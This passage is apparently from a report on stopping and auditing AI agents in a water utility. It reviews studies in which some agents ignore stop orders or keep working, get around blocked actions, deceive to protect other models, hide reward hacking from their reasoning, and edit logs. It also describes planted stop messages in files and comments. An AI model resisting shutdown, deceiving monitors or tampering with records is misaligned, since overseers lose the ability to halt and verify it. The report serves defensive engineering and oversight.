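Some of the apparent resistance was confusion. In 18.5% of the labelled SWE-chat cases, the agent agreed to stop but chose "defer", which registers a delay. These cases account for nearly half of the non-compliance with direct stops in those sessions, almost all of it Qwen's. But 61% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies came after the software had confirmed the signature, so confusion about the sender cannot explain all of the non-compliance.

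The study does not show how often the agents recognised the test. Two other models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave a reference set of genuine transcripts. Before the stop exchange, the SWE-chat sessions scored only 0.43, so the exchange makes ordinary work look like a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, real compliance could be lower than the rates in the table.

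### Other measurements

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents run a live check of a server's health and told them to halt partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, never stopped in 40 attempts. They did not mention the instruction when it appeared at the end of a command's output. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 attempts.

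Munirathinam also wrote a small program, an interceptor, that scans every tool result and ends the agent's run when it finds a halt. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs, while the same models stopped on their own in 28 of 120. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of those 28, and no other model, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in more than five of its 20 runs. The interceptor's result is unsurprising because it runs independently of the model, but the test confirms that it worked with six different models and never stopped a run by mistake.

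OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a long section on alignment but reports no test of whether the model stops on request. The closest results concern what the model does after something blocks it. When an automatic reviewer had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Sol looked for another way in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is clear progress, but it doesn't show whether Astra would end a whole task on request, since a refusal blocks only one action. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

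### Planted stops

Biyani and colleagues also tested their messages without signatures, so the agent could not check who had sent them. They then hid the managerial message in files and query results that the agent would read during its work, as an attacker might. When the message is hidden this way, the agent should not stop. The table covers Terminal-Bench and counts every reply other than a stop as a failure, which is stricter than their scoring of the signed runs.

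| Model | Failed to stop, signed request | Failed to stop, unsigned request | Stopped for planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

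If an agent obeys any text telling it to stop, anyone who can get text in front of it can halt it. At the water utility, an intruder could write in a work order's comment field that a human overseer has ordered an emergency halt, and an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably obey. An agent that demands proof may ignore a real order. Qwen ignored every planted message, but it also failed to stop for nearly half of the real ones.

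The dilemma is less strict than these two models suggest. With the same managerial wording, Claude Fable 5 stopped for 48 of 50 real requests and only one of 32 planted ones, so it presumably picked up on clues such as where the text appeared. But it failed to stop for 70% of the unsigned token-budget warnings, which suggests its judgement depends heavily on wording. The figures for planted requests are also rough, since there were only 32 per model, 20 of them in code files.

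The same dilemma makes Munirathinam's results look less bad. An instruction to halt at the end of a command's output looks just like a prompt injection, and developers train models to ignore instructions there. OpenAI reports that resistance to such injections in its own tests rose from 96.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with GPT-6 Astra. This training may make agents harder to stop through the text they read while working. That is probably a good tradeoff, provided operators have another way to stop them.

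### What a signature solves

If the operator signs each stop message, an agent can in principle obey every genuine stop and ignore the rest. An attacker who can edit a file cannot produce a valid signature without the operator's private key. Because the signature also covers the task's identifier, the attacker cannot reuse an old stop message in a new task.

Six of the seven models failed less often with signed requests on Terminal-Bench, and Kimi and Fable improved greatly. DeepSeek did much worse, mostly because it gave replies that neither stopped nor continued. Perhaps the longer instructions gave it more ways to answer in the wrong form.

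A signature protects the agent only if something checks it. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped for 99.7% of the signed requests on Terminal-Bench but verified only 6.9% of them. An agent that rarely checks signatures might stop just as readily for a forged request. Biyani and colleagues did not plant any messages in the signed runs, so they did not measure how well signatures protect against planted stop requests.

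If stopping an agent requires a key, a thief or malicious insider who has the key can stop the agent at will. The system also can't distinguish a shift worker whose key card fails from an impostor. The utility can avoid the problem of failed cards by installing a physical stop button in the control room, because anyone who can reach the button needs no further proof of authority.

The utility could also have a separate service check each signature before the message reaches the model, so that the agent doesn't have to. But a service that can recognise a genuine stop order can also close the gateway, so the stop would work whether or not the agent agrees to it.

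### Why the binding stop cannot depend on the agent

The case for relying on outside stops has three premises:

1. Agents' compliance with stop requests falls short of certainty where researchers have measured it, and is unknown elsewhere.
2. A stop that protects a physical process has to work almost every time.
3. Operators can build stops that work whatever the agent does.

If all three hold, the stop that protects the plant should be one that does not need the agent's cooperation.

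The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, actively resisted in at most 0.3% of the signed tests in any setting, but it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. If a model complied in all of 300 independent tests, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 100. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Biyani and colleagues ran 3,000 tests per model in each setting, but they drew them from only 50 tasks, none of which involved a plant. If only some kinds of task provoke resistance, 50 tasks without a failure still leave room for nearly 6% of tasks to provoke it.

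More importantly, these tests interrupted agents doing ordinary work. A utility will most need to stop its agent when the agent has misread its goal, is trying to get around an obstacle, or is under an attacker's control. An agent in any of these states is probably less likely to comply. A safety system also needs to be separate from the component it stops, but a stop request relies on the faulty agent to carry it out.

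If an agent only drafts work orders for staff to approve, a request to stop that fails once in 50 times may be good enough, because staff can ignore the drafts. That failure rate is too high for an agent that controls chlorine dosing, where even safety integrity level 2 allows less than one failure in a hundred uses.

Stops enforced outside the agent can also fail. Munirathinam notes that the interceptor does not stop an agent that runs outside the loop it monitors, and a gateway block does not disable the agent's office accounts. But the utility can test these mechanisms on its own equipment, and the results should hold until someone changes that equipment. A new version of the model, by contrast, could invalidate a test of whether the agent obeys stop commands.

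*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews theoretical work suggesting that it will be hard to train agents to obey every stop command. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent that pursues goals consistently has a reason to avoid shutdown. A large enough reward for finishing the task can outweigh any finite penalty for disobedience. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the stop command must therefore rank above every other objective, with no trade-offs between them. Their solution still assumes that the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

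These results are about idealised decision-makers, and it is unclear how well they describe language models. Much of the resistance in ShutdownMod looks more like distraction or doubt than strategy. The theory is mainly a reason not to assume that the good results of 2026 will carry over to more capable agents.

A second AI agent also makes a poor outside stop. According to the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026), researchers at two Californian universities found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to keep other AI systems from being shut down. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes one such test, in which a model scores another agent's work under a company policy that shuts down any agent scoring below 80. The work deserves less than 80, so an honest score would shut the other agent down. If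 the utility uses one agent to supervise another, the supervisor may raise alarms, but stopping should never require its approval.

### What a cooperative agent still adds

An outside stop can leave work half done. Suppose the utility's agent is replacing an outdated work order for a failing pump. It has closed the old order and is about to create the new one when the gateway blocks it, so the pump has no work order. A cooperative agent would create the new order before stopping.

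Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt messages allows for this. The agent should complete only the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state, then give the reason for the halt and a short account of what it has done. Agents could easily use this exception as an excuse to continue, since "nearly finished" was among the reasons they gave for carrying on. The utility should therefore list the finishing steps it allows and exclude changes to the chlorine dose.

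Redirecting an agent without ending its work also requires the agent's cooperation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to make such redirection possible mid-task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measures it in web-browsing agents by counting the actions they take to reach the new goal after an interruption. According to Munirathinam, strong models still have difficulty handling such interruptions.

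The utility can combine both kinds of stop by asking the agent to stop and then blocking it soon afterwards, whatever it replies. Some processes don't leave time to ask. In the chlorine example, staff who decide by hand have only 5 seconds to spare within the recommended limit, so they should block at once. The automatic block leaves about 4 minutes, which is enough to give the agent 30 seconds to finish.

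For dosing, it is simpler for the gateway to first remove the agent's permission to change anything in the plant, while leaving it able to read data and write to staff. Staff then ask the agent what it was doing and what remains unfinished. A good answer could save them an hour of searching, but agents can misreport their own actions, so staff should check the answer against records that the agent did not write.

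## Audit trails: what must be recorded and how the record is protected

An audit trail is a record that lets a third party reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and with what information. The third party might be a regulator, an insurer or the utility's own engineers investigating an overdose. They usually did not see the events, and they cannot rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

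A plant's audit trail must record what the agent did, which agent and version it was, who gave it the authority to act, what information it had, and how its action affected the physical process.

A list of permissions does not show what an agent did or why. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, observes that security teams can say what an agent is allowed to do and asks whether they can prove what it did. The water utility's permissions show that its agent may set the chlorine target anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 milligrams per litre, but not that it chose 2.1 on Tuesday morning because a sensor had stuck.

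### One dosing change, field by field

If the river is getting cloudier and the agent proposes raising the target from 2.0 to 2.1, the utility could keep a record like the one below.

| Field | Entry for this change | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 48,213, the same in every system that handles the request | Gateway |
| Agent | Dosing agent 1, with the public key that verified its signature | Gateway |
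| Version | Model release, software build, and the exact instructions, tool list and memory in use | Agent's host system |
| Trigger and task | 15-minute timer; routine dosing review | Agent's host system |
| Delegation chain | Plant manager authorised dosing reviews until 31 March; orchestrator passed this review to dosing agent 1 until 10:30 | Identity system |
| Information used | Cloudiness, flow and chlorine readings, each with its sensor and time; two work orders, including comments | Historian and maintenance system |
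| Action requested | Change chlorine target from 2.0 to 2.1 mg per litre | Gateway |
| Reason given | "River cloudier since 08:00" | Agent |
| Human approval | Shift operator 14 at 10:15:38, with a copy of what the operator's screen showed | Approval panel |
| Policy decision | Allowed at 10:15:41 under version 17 of the rules, with the result of each rule | Policy decision point |
| Command delivered | Supervisory system accepted 2.1 at 10:15:42; controller reported 2.1 at 10:15:44 | Supervisory system |
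| Physical effect | Pump output rose from 2.0 to 2.1 kg of chlorine an hour by 10:16:10 | Historian |
| Stop | None. Otherwise: who ordered it and when, when it took effect, and how the utility knows | Stop panel and gateway |

The agent writes only one of these entries, its stated reason. The others come from systems that the agent should be unable to alter, and the shared request number lets an investigator link all the entries.

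The version entry is long because nobody can count on replaying the event. The same prompt may lead to a different action later, so the utility has to store what the agent received and did at the time.

The delegation chain shows how authority passed from a person to the agent, with an expiry time at each step. It should start with a named person and the document that gave that person the power to delegate. Technical records often lack this information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. The paper proposes a registry that ties each agent to a legal person. A single utility can get much of the benefit by recording which manager is responsible for each agent.

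Recording what the agent read matters most in cases like the one where the contractor's comment led the agent to raise the dose. The contractor does not appear in the delegation chain, and the policy decision looks correct, so an investigator could find the comment only through the list of what the agent had read.

The utility needs the same record for requests that the policy decision point refuses. Refused requests change nothing in the plant, but a series of them may be the only sign of a near-miss. The utility also needs records of events other than requests to the plant, such as credential access, memory updates and the installation of new skills, all of which Pirch and colleagues say agent software should log. Any of these could explain a strange dosing decision made days later.

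### Two times for every stop

The log must record both when staff ordered a stop and when it took effect. If staff order a stop at 10:21:30 and the utility waits for a 15-minute credential to expire, the agent may keep its access until 10:36:30. A log with only the first time would make the response look prompt, even though an overdose could have continued for another 15 minutes.

The stop takes effect when the agent can no longer act, which may be after the operator's screen shows "stopped". The best evidence that it has taken effect is the gateway's refusal of the agent's next command. If the agent sends no further commands, the utility can use the gateway's confirmation that the block is active, or the expiry time of the last valid credential. The pump's response belongs in the entry for the physical effect, because equipment takes time to move.

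### Actions, reasoning and measurements

The term "logs" often covers three kinds of record that can be used to prove different things. An action log lists the commands an agent issued and how other systems responded. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out what to do. An independent plant measurement comes from an instrument that the agent cannot write to or reconfigure.

Suppose the action log shows a target of 2.1 kilograms of chlorine an hour while the pump is delivering 5. Either the equipment is faulty or a command reached the controller by a route the log does not cover. An investigator needs the measurement to detect the overdose and the action log to help find who or what caused it.

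A measurement is independent only if the agent cannot change it. In the earlier example of scope creep, the utility's agent could have falsified the historian's chlorine readings. The utility should send a copy of the readings from the safety system's sensor directly to a separate store. It could then compare the two sets, and a difference would be worth investigating even if both looked normal.

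### How far a reasoning trace counts as evidence

The hardest question in an investigation is why the agent did what it did. A reasoning trace may not answer it, even when it appears to, because the text may leave out what actually drove the model.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' reasoning traces disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a complete trace would have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models on six tasks with flawed scoring. The models learned to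 exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six tasks their traces mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more candid, but the 2026 incidents give little reason to be confident of that. In those incidents, Anthropic's models wrote that they were in a simulation while they were attacking real systems.

Traces are nevertheless useful for finding misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of certain cheats when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers then penalised the cheating model for suspicious reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without revealing this in its reasoning.

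A trace is thus much more useful for raising suspicion than for ruling it out. If the utility's agent writes that it will try another account because the gateway refused it, staff can check that claim against the gateway's log. If the agent writes only that the river is cloudy, staff can check whether it was, but they learn very little about why the agent raised the dose, because it may have had another reason as well.

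The utility should therefore keep the trace and label it as the agent's own statement. Some AI companies give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which a second model may have written, so the record should also show when the trace is a summary.

### Accountability risks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use "accountability risks" to mean the ways an agent's design can obscure what caused an action. Agents may start secondary tasks or sub-agents that operators cannot see, and tools may act outside the part of the system operators monitor. Agents can work faster than people can follow, and their logs tend to be long, repetitive and loosely structured.

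In the agencies' scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents each make a limited decision in a shared task, such as approving payments or updating records, and the result is wrong. Because the logs are scattered and the agents' reasoning is opaque, the organisation cannot establish which component caused the error or who is responsible for it.

In the earlier example, one sub-agent invents a missing sensor reading and another acts on it. The first agent's log would show a completed repair, and the second's would show a sensible response to low chlorine. Both logs would be accurate, and someone would find the mistake only by tracing the reading from one log to the other.

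This is why the agencies ask for unified audit logs of all exchanges between agents. They also want the logs to show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, so an investigator could trace the invented reading to its source.

The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs. One of AISI's agents showed why in the summer's tests, when it edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. Pirch and colleagues found that most agent programs keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or skill can overwrite. Just by sending messages to the agent, they tampered with the logs of three of the four programs they tested. They failed only against Nanobot, a deliberately minimal program. They also evaded the security audit feature in both programs that had one.

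An agent's software can send events to a separate collector that accepts new entries but has no command to change or delete old ones. Placing the collector at the gateway is better, because there it can record the agent's requests directly instead of relying on the agent's software to report them.

Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved them. This would have stopped the patching agent that deleted firewall logs at an insider's request, provided the insider was not also the reviewer. Quarantine does not prevent losses that involve no deletion request. Many systems overwrite their oldest entries when storage runs out, so an agent could erase an incriminating entry by generating enough harmless ones. Ordinary maintenance can also erase records, as when OpenAI destroyed its agents' first message board in July by rebuilding the server. The utility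 should set an alert for nearly full storage and copy the logs before it rebuilds anything.

The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the system logs, and detecting discrepancies between what an agent says and what it does. If the agent reports that it has raised the target to 2.1, one monitor could compare this with the gateway's log and another with the pump's output.

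The agencies ask for tool results in a "human-readable format" but do not specify which fields to record or how long to keep the records, leaving those decisions to operators. They also advise storage-efficient logging, which operators could use to justify deleting much of the record.

How long problems take to discover is a reasonable guide to how long to keep records. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened. An organisation that kept records for only six months, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would have deleted the evidence by then. A utility could keep complete records for a year, and the much smaller set of records covering dosing changes, refusals, permission changes and stops for several years.

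### The Singapore Consensus and the American practices

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during its work and afterwards. It calls for more detail about reasoning than the six agencies do, and recommends that developers log how an agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Because traces are unreliable, these entries are best treated as claims, especially those about influence, since a model may not be able to report what influenced it.

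They also divide the work. Developers build the logging, operators configure it and protect the logs, and whoever runs the orchestration layer keeps the trail coherent across agents and organisations. If the utility rents its agent from a supplier, the contract should specify who keeps which records and how quickly the utility can obtain them. Otherwise, an investigation could stall for lack of the supplier's records.

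OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, so they can check its work without approving each step. In the control room, this could be a running list of dosing changes and work orders. Shift staff know what is normal for their plant, so with this list they might well catch mistakes sooner than if only specialists read the log.

NIST, NSA and CISA list "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" as the fifth of their ten practices, at the start of the response stage and ahead of the practice on mitigating and shutting down the activity. The practices need not be carried out in that order, and at a waterworks, bringing the chlorine under control still comes before collecting evidence. Having the evidence already on another machine when the alarm sounds mostly removes the conflict between the two. Routing agents' network access through a monitored gateway, as the agencies advise,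 also helps because the gateway's log survives whatever happens to the agent's computer.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework would tie every action, from planning to tool use, to a cryptographic chain of evidence. The cryptography can make changes to a log detectable but cannot prevent them, so "tamper-proof", as such logs are sometimes called, is too strong.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

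A hash chain links each log record to all the records before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the previous record, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is the hash function. The first record uses an agreed starting value, h_0.

A toy hash function is simple enough to follow by hand. Each record is a chlorine target in tenths of a milligram per litre, so 2.0 milligrams per litre becomes 20. The function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. The starting hash is 5.

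The agent sets targets of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.1. The first hash is 7 × 5 + 20 = 55. The second is 7 × 55 + 22 = 407, of which the last two digits, 07, are kept. The third is 7 × 7 + 21 = 70. Later, someone changes the second record to 2.0.

| Record | Chlorine target | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 2.2, altered to 2.0 | 07 | 05 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 70 | 56 |

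An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 05 for the second record, but the log has 07. If the culprit has also changed the logged 07 to 05, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the auditor gets 56 and the log has 70. Deleting the second record also causes a mismatch, because the third hash was computed from the second.

The toy function offers no real protection, since anyone could find another record that gives 07. With SHA-256, someone who altered a record would have to recompute every hash from that record onwards.

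### Why the latest hash has to be lodged elsewhere

Anyone who controls the log server can easily recompute the hashes. In the example, they would store 05 and 56, and the altered log would pass every check. A laptop could rebuild a full day's chain in seconds. Digital signatures do not solve this by themselves, because whoever controls the server can usually make it sign the new chain too.

The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to someone the culprit doesn't control. If the utility gave a regulator the value 70 at 11:00, nobody can later pass off a chain ending in 56 as that morning's log. A single hash protects every record before it and reveals nothing useful about their contents, so the regulator doesn't need to see the log until there is something to investigate.

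Where to store the hash depends on whom the utility is guarding against. A second server with separate administrators may be enough against an intruder or a misbehaving agent, but it will not satisfy an outsider who suspects the utility itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs, which provide evidence of tampering but still require outsiders to trust the operator if the operator runs them. The paper's design records hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. Alternatives include trusted timestamping services and transparency logs, which are public records that can be added to but not changed. A utility has little need for a blockchain if a regulator or a timestamping company can record the hash.

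The utility should name in advance the recipient of its log hashes. Otherwise, it could keep two versions of the log, send the hash of each to a different recipient, and later produce whichever version suited it.

Someone who controls the server can still rewrite anything recorded since the last deposit without detection. Suppose an operator runs 40 agents that each take 2,000 steps a day, producing 80,000 records. Hourly deposits would leave up to about 3,300 records open to such changes, while deposits every minute would leave about 56. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a day of deposits every minute adds up to only 46 kilobytes.

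Stops, refusals and alarms should trigger a deposit immediately, because somebody is most likely to want to rewrite the records of these events. The recipient should also raise an alarm if a deposit does not arrive. If someone cuts off the last hour of a log, the shorter chain is still valid, and only a missing or mismatched deposit would reveal the cut.

### What an intact chain leaves out

A hash chain protects the integrity of the records in it, but it cannot show that the log is complete, because an action that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system for agents that uses hash chains and blockchain deposits. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, and the system protects only the events that reach the recorder.

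*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves more generally that a log cannot justify a claim of compliance. Two companies could give an auditor identical logs with valid signatures and deposits, even though one company's agent stayed within its limits and the other's broke them once in an action that was never logged. The auditor could not tell the companies apart. But one authentic record of a forbidden action can be enough to refute a claim of compliance, if the auditor also has a complete list of the permissions the agent held.

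*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The utility can make omissions harder by having the gateway record each command before forwarding it. If the gateway cannot write the record, it does not forward the command, so every dosing change that passes through the gateway has an entry. This rule should apply only to agents, because operators' commands and the safety system must keep working when the log server fails. Otherwise, a full disk could prevent staff from correcting an overdose.

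The wait for the record would hardly matter, since *Agent Flight Recorder* aims for less than a millisecond per event.

Commands that bypass the gateway still go unrecorded, so an outside log has to cover more than the gateway. To find out what their test agents had done, Pirch and colleagues recorded events from inside the operating system's kernel, beneath the agents' software. Even there, a monitor attached to one program could miss other programs that program launched, so they extended it to follow those programs and any containers the agent started. A utility could monitor the computer that hosts its agent in the same way.

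### Too much to read

Complete records soon become too long for people to read. If each of the 80,000 daily steps produces 30 kilobytes, the 40 agents generate 2.4 gigabytes a day and about 440 gigabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But each record would run to roughly 5,000 words, and even skimming a single day's log at 10 seconds per record would take 222 hours, or about 28 people working eight-hour shifts.

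Reading a random 1% of the records takes a reviewer just over two hours a day and gives only a 1% chance of seeing any particular record. Reading every record of a certain kind is more useful. The dosing agent can change the target at most 96 times a day, so a member of staff could check a full day's changes in 16 minutes. Refused requests, permission changes and stops also deserve individual attention, and a healthy system should produce few of them.

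Software has to review the rest, and the six agencies recommend combining automated analysis with human review. Simple rules suit the cases engineers can foresee, such as a work order that closes without a technician's visit. A language model can look for more unusual patterns, but if it wrongly flagged even one record in 1,000, staff would receive 80 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these would occupy one person for nearly seven hours, and staff who get that many false alarms soon stop taking them seriously.

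A reviewing model also reads text that outsiders may have written, and a comment in a work order could tell it to ignore the rest of the record. It should therefore only be able to raise alerts, and simple rules should run alongside it. An agent's reasoning can also mislead the reviewing model, as happened with some of Anthropic's monitors. To reduce this problem, the utility could have the model first judge the actions and plant measurements alone, then read the reasoning for further grounds for suspicion.

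Much of an agent's log is repeated text. The agent's software often sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, and a simple log stores all of it again each time. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash saves space without losing evidence, and it makes the log easier to read.

### Secrets and personal data

A more detailed log is more valuable to a thief. The agent's log could hold passwords that passed through a tool, customers' addresses from work orders, and details of how the plant controls its chlorine. Google's approach to agent security treats logs as a target and protects them separately. Pirch and colleagues similarly conclude that logging has to be selective and access to logs restricted.

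Passwords and keys should never enter the log. An identifier is enough to show which credential the agent used. Personal data is harder to handle. An investigator may need it, but privacy law may require the utility to delete it, and deleting it from a hash chain would look like tampering.

A common solution is to keep the sensitive text in a separate encrypted store and put only its hash in the chain. The utility can then delete the text while the chain stays valid. However, anyone with the hash could recover a short item, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible value until one matched. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the utility deletes the random value along with the text.

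Outsiders may also need to check one record without seeing the others, which a Merkle tree allows. The logging software combines the records' hashes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single value covers the whole day. To prove that a record belongs to that day, the utility reveals the record and one additional hash for each level of the tree, or 17 hashes for 80,000 records. A regulator could verify one dosing change this way without seeing the customers' addresses.

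*Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts the contents of records by default and allows disclosure of individual events. The paper describes a hash-chained audit format for agents in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft suggests that a common record format may be coming, but it includes neither selective disclosure nor blockchain deposits.

### Equipment that records little

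Many older controllers that run machinery keep no log, or only a short one that overwrites itself. Modbus, an industrial protocol from the 1970s that is still widely used, has a command for changing a setting that includes the setting's location and new value but has no field for the sender. The controller may therefore show that the target is 2.1 but hold no evidence of whether an agent, a technician or an intruder set it.

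The historian can supply only some of the missing records. To save space, many historians store a new value only when it differs from the last stored value by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.2 milligrams per litre, the historian does not record the change from 2.0 to 2.1. The utility should switch off this filter for every setting the agent can change.

Unnoticed clock errors can make recorded events appear in the wrong order. A controller whose clock loses a second a day will be 90 seconds slow after three months. If a gateway block takes 5 seconds to work, that error could make the pump appear to respond before anyone ordered the stop. The utility can synchronise the clocks, or have the gateway regularly record the difference between its own clock and each controller's.

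To record the commands themselves, engineers can attach a network tap on the controller's side of the gateway. The tap copies passing traffic to a recorder but cannot send anything, so it cannot disturb the plant. It captures commands from every source on that stretch of network, including a laptop plugged in behind the gateway, whose commands would never appear in the agent's log.

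## Legal duties and the power to order a stop

Most of the controls described so far are recommendations that a utility can usually ignore without breaking the law. Legislation addresses whether an operator must be able to stop its own agent and keep logs, and who else may order a stop. The EU has answered the first question in a law whose relevant parts take effect in December 2027. American proposals mostly concern the second and would bind AI companies, but a utility could still lose the use of its agent as a result.

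### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and one entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

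| Provision | Who must comply | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | The people overseeing the system can intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
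| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system; suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a risk |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

A utility that buys a finished agent is a deployer. If it builds its own agent on a rented model, it is probably also the provider and has to meet every duty in the table. It also becomes the provider if it buys an office assistant and connects it to chlorine dosing, because under Article 25 a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

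The stop-button clause sets no response time, and it does not require the button to work independently of the agent's software or to reach sub-agents. Its "safe state" refers to the AI system, so a supplier might argue that an agent complies if it halts cleanly, even if the controller goes on dosing at 10 milligrams per litre. That argument ought to fail, because the purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but no court has ruled on it.

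Article 26(5) may matter more in practice, because it requires staff to stop the agent, not just to be able to. If they noticed that the agent had held the chlorine target at 1.8 through a week of heavy rain, and had reason to think the water may be unsafe, they would have to suspend the agent and report the problem. A utility that cannot run the plant without its agent could comply only by cutting off the water.

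The Act's logging duties require less than a full audit trail. The logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, but the Act does not require them to be tamper-evident or to record a delegation chain or the time at which a stop took effect.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain every provision in the table. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the delay applies to both providers and deployers,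 and the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, so suppliers still have no harmonised standard for designing a stop button.

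Agents already in use may be exempt from the duties for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

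This gives a utility an incentive to install its agent in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged, which is difficult because AI companies often replace their models. It is not settled whether swapping the model counts as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new model can respond differently to a refusal or a stop request, so there is a good case that an unplanned swap qualifies.

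Some duties apply now. Data Protection Report notes that providers and deployers must already support AI literacy among staff who work with their systems. Separately from the AI Act, the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers larger drinking-water suppliers and requires measures on access control, incident handling, business continuity and the security of their own suppliers. An agent with a permanent password to the dosing system could therefore be a legal problem for an EU utility well before 2027.

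### Which agents are safety components

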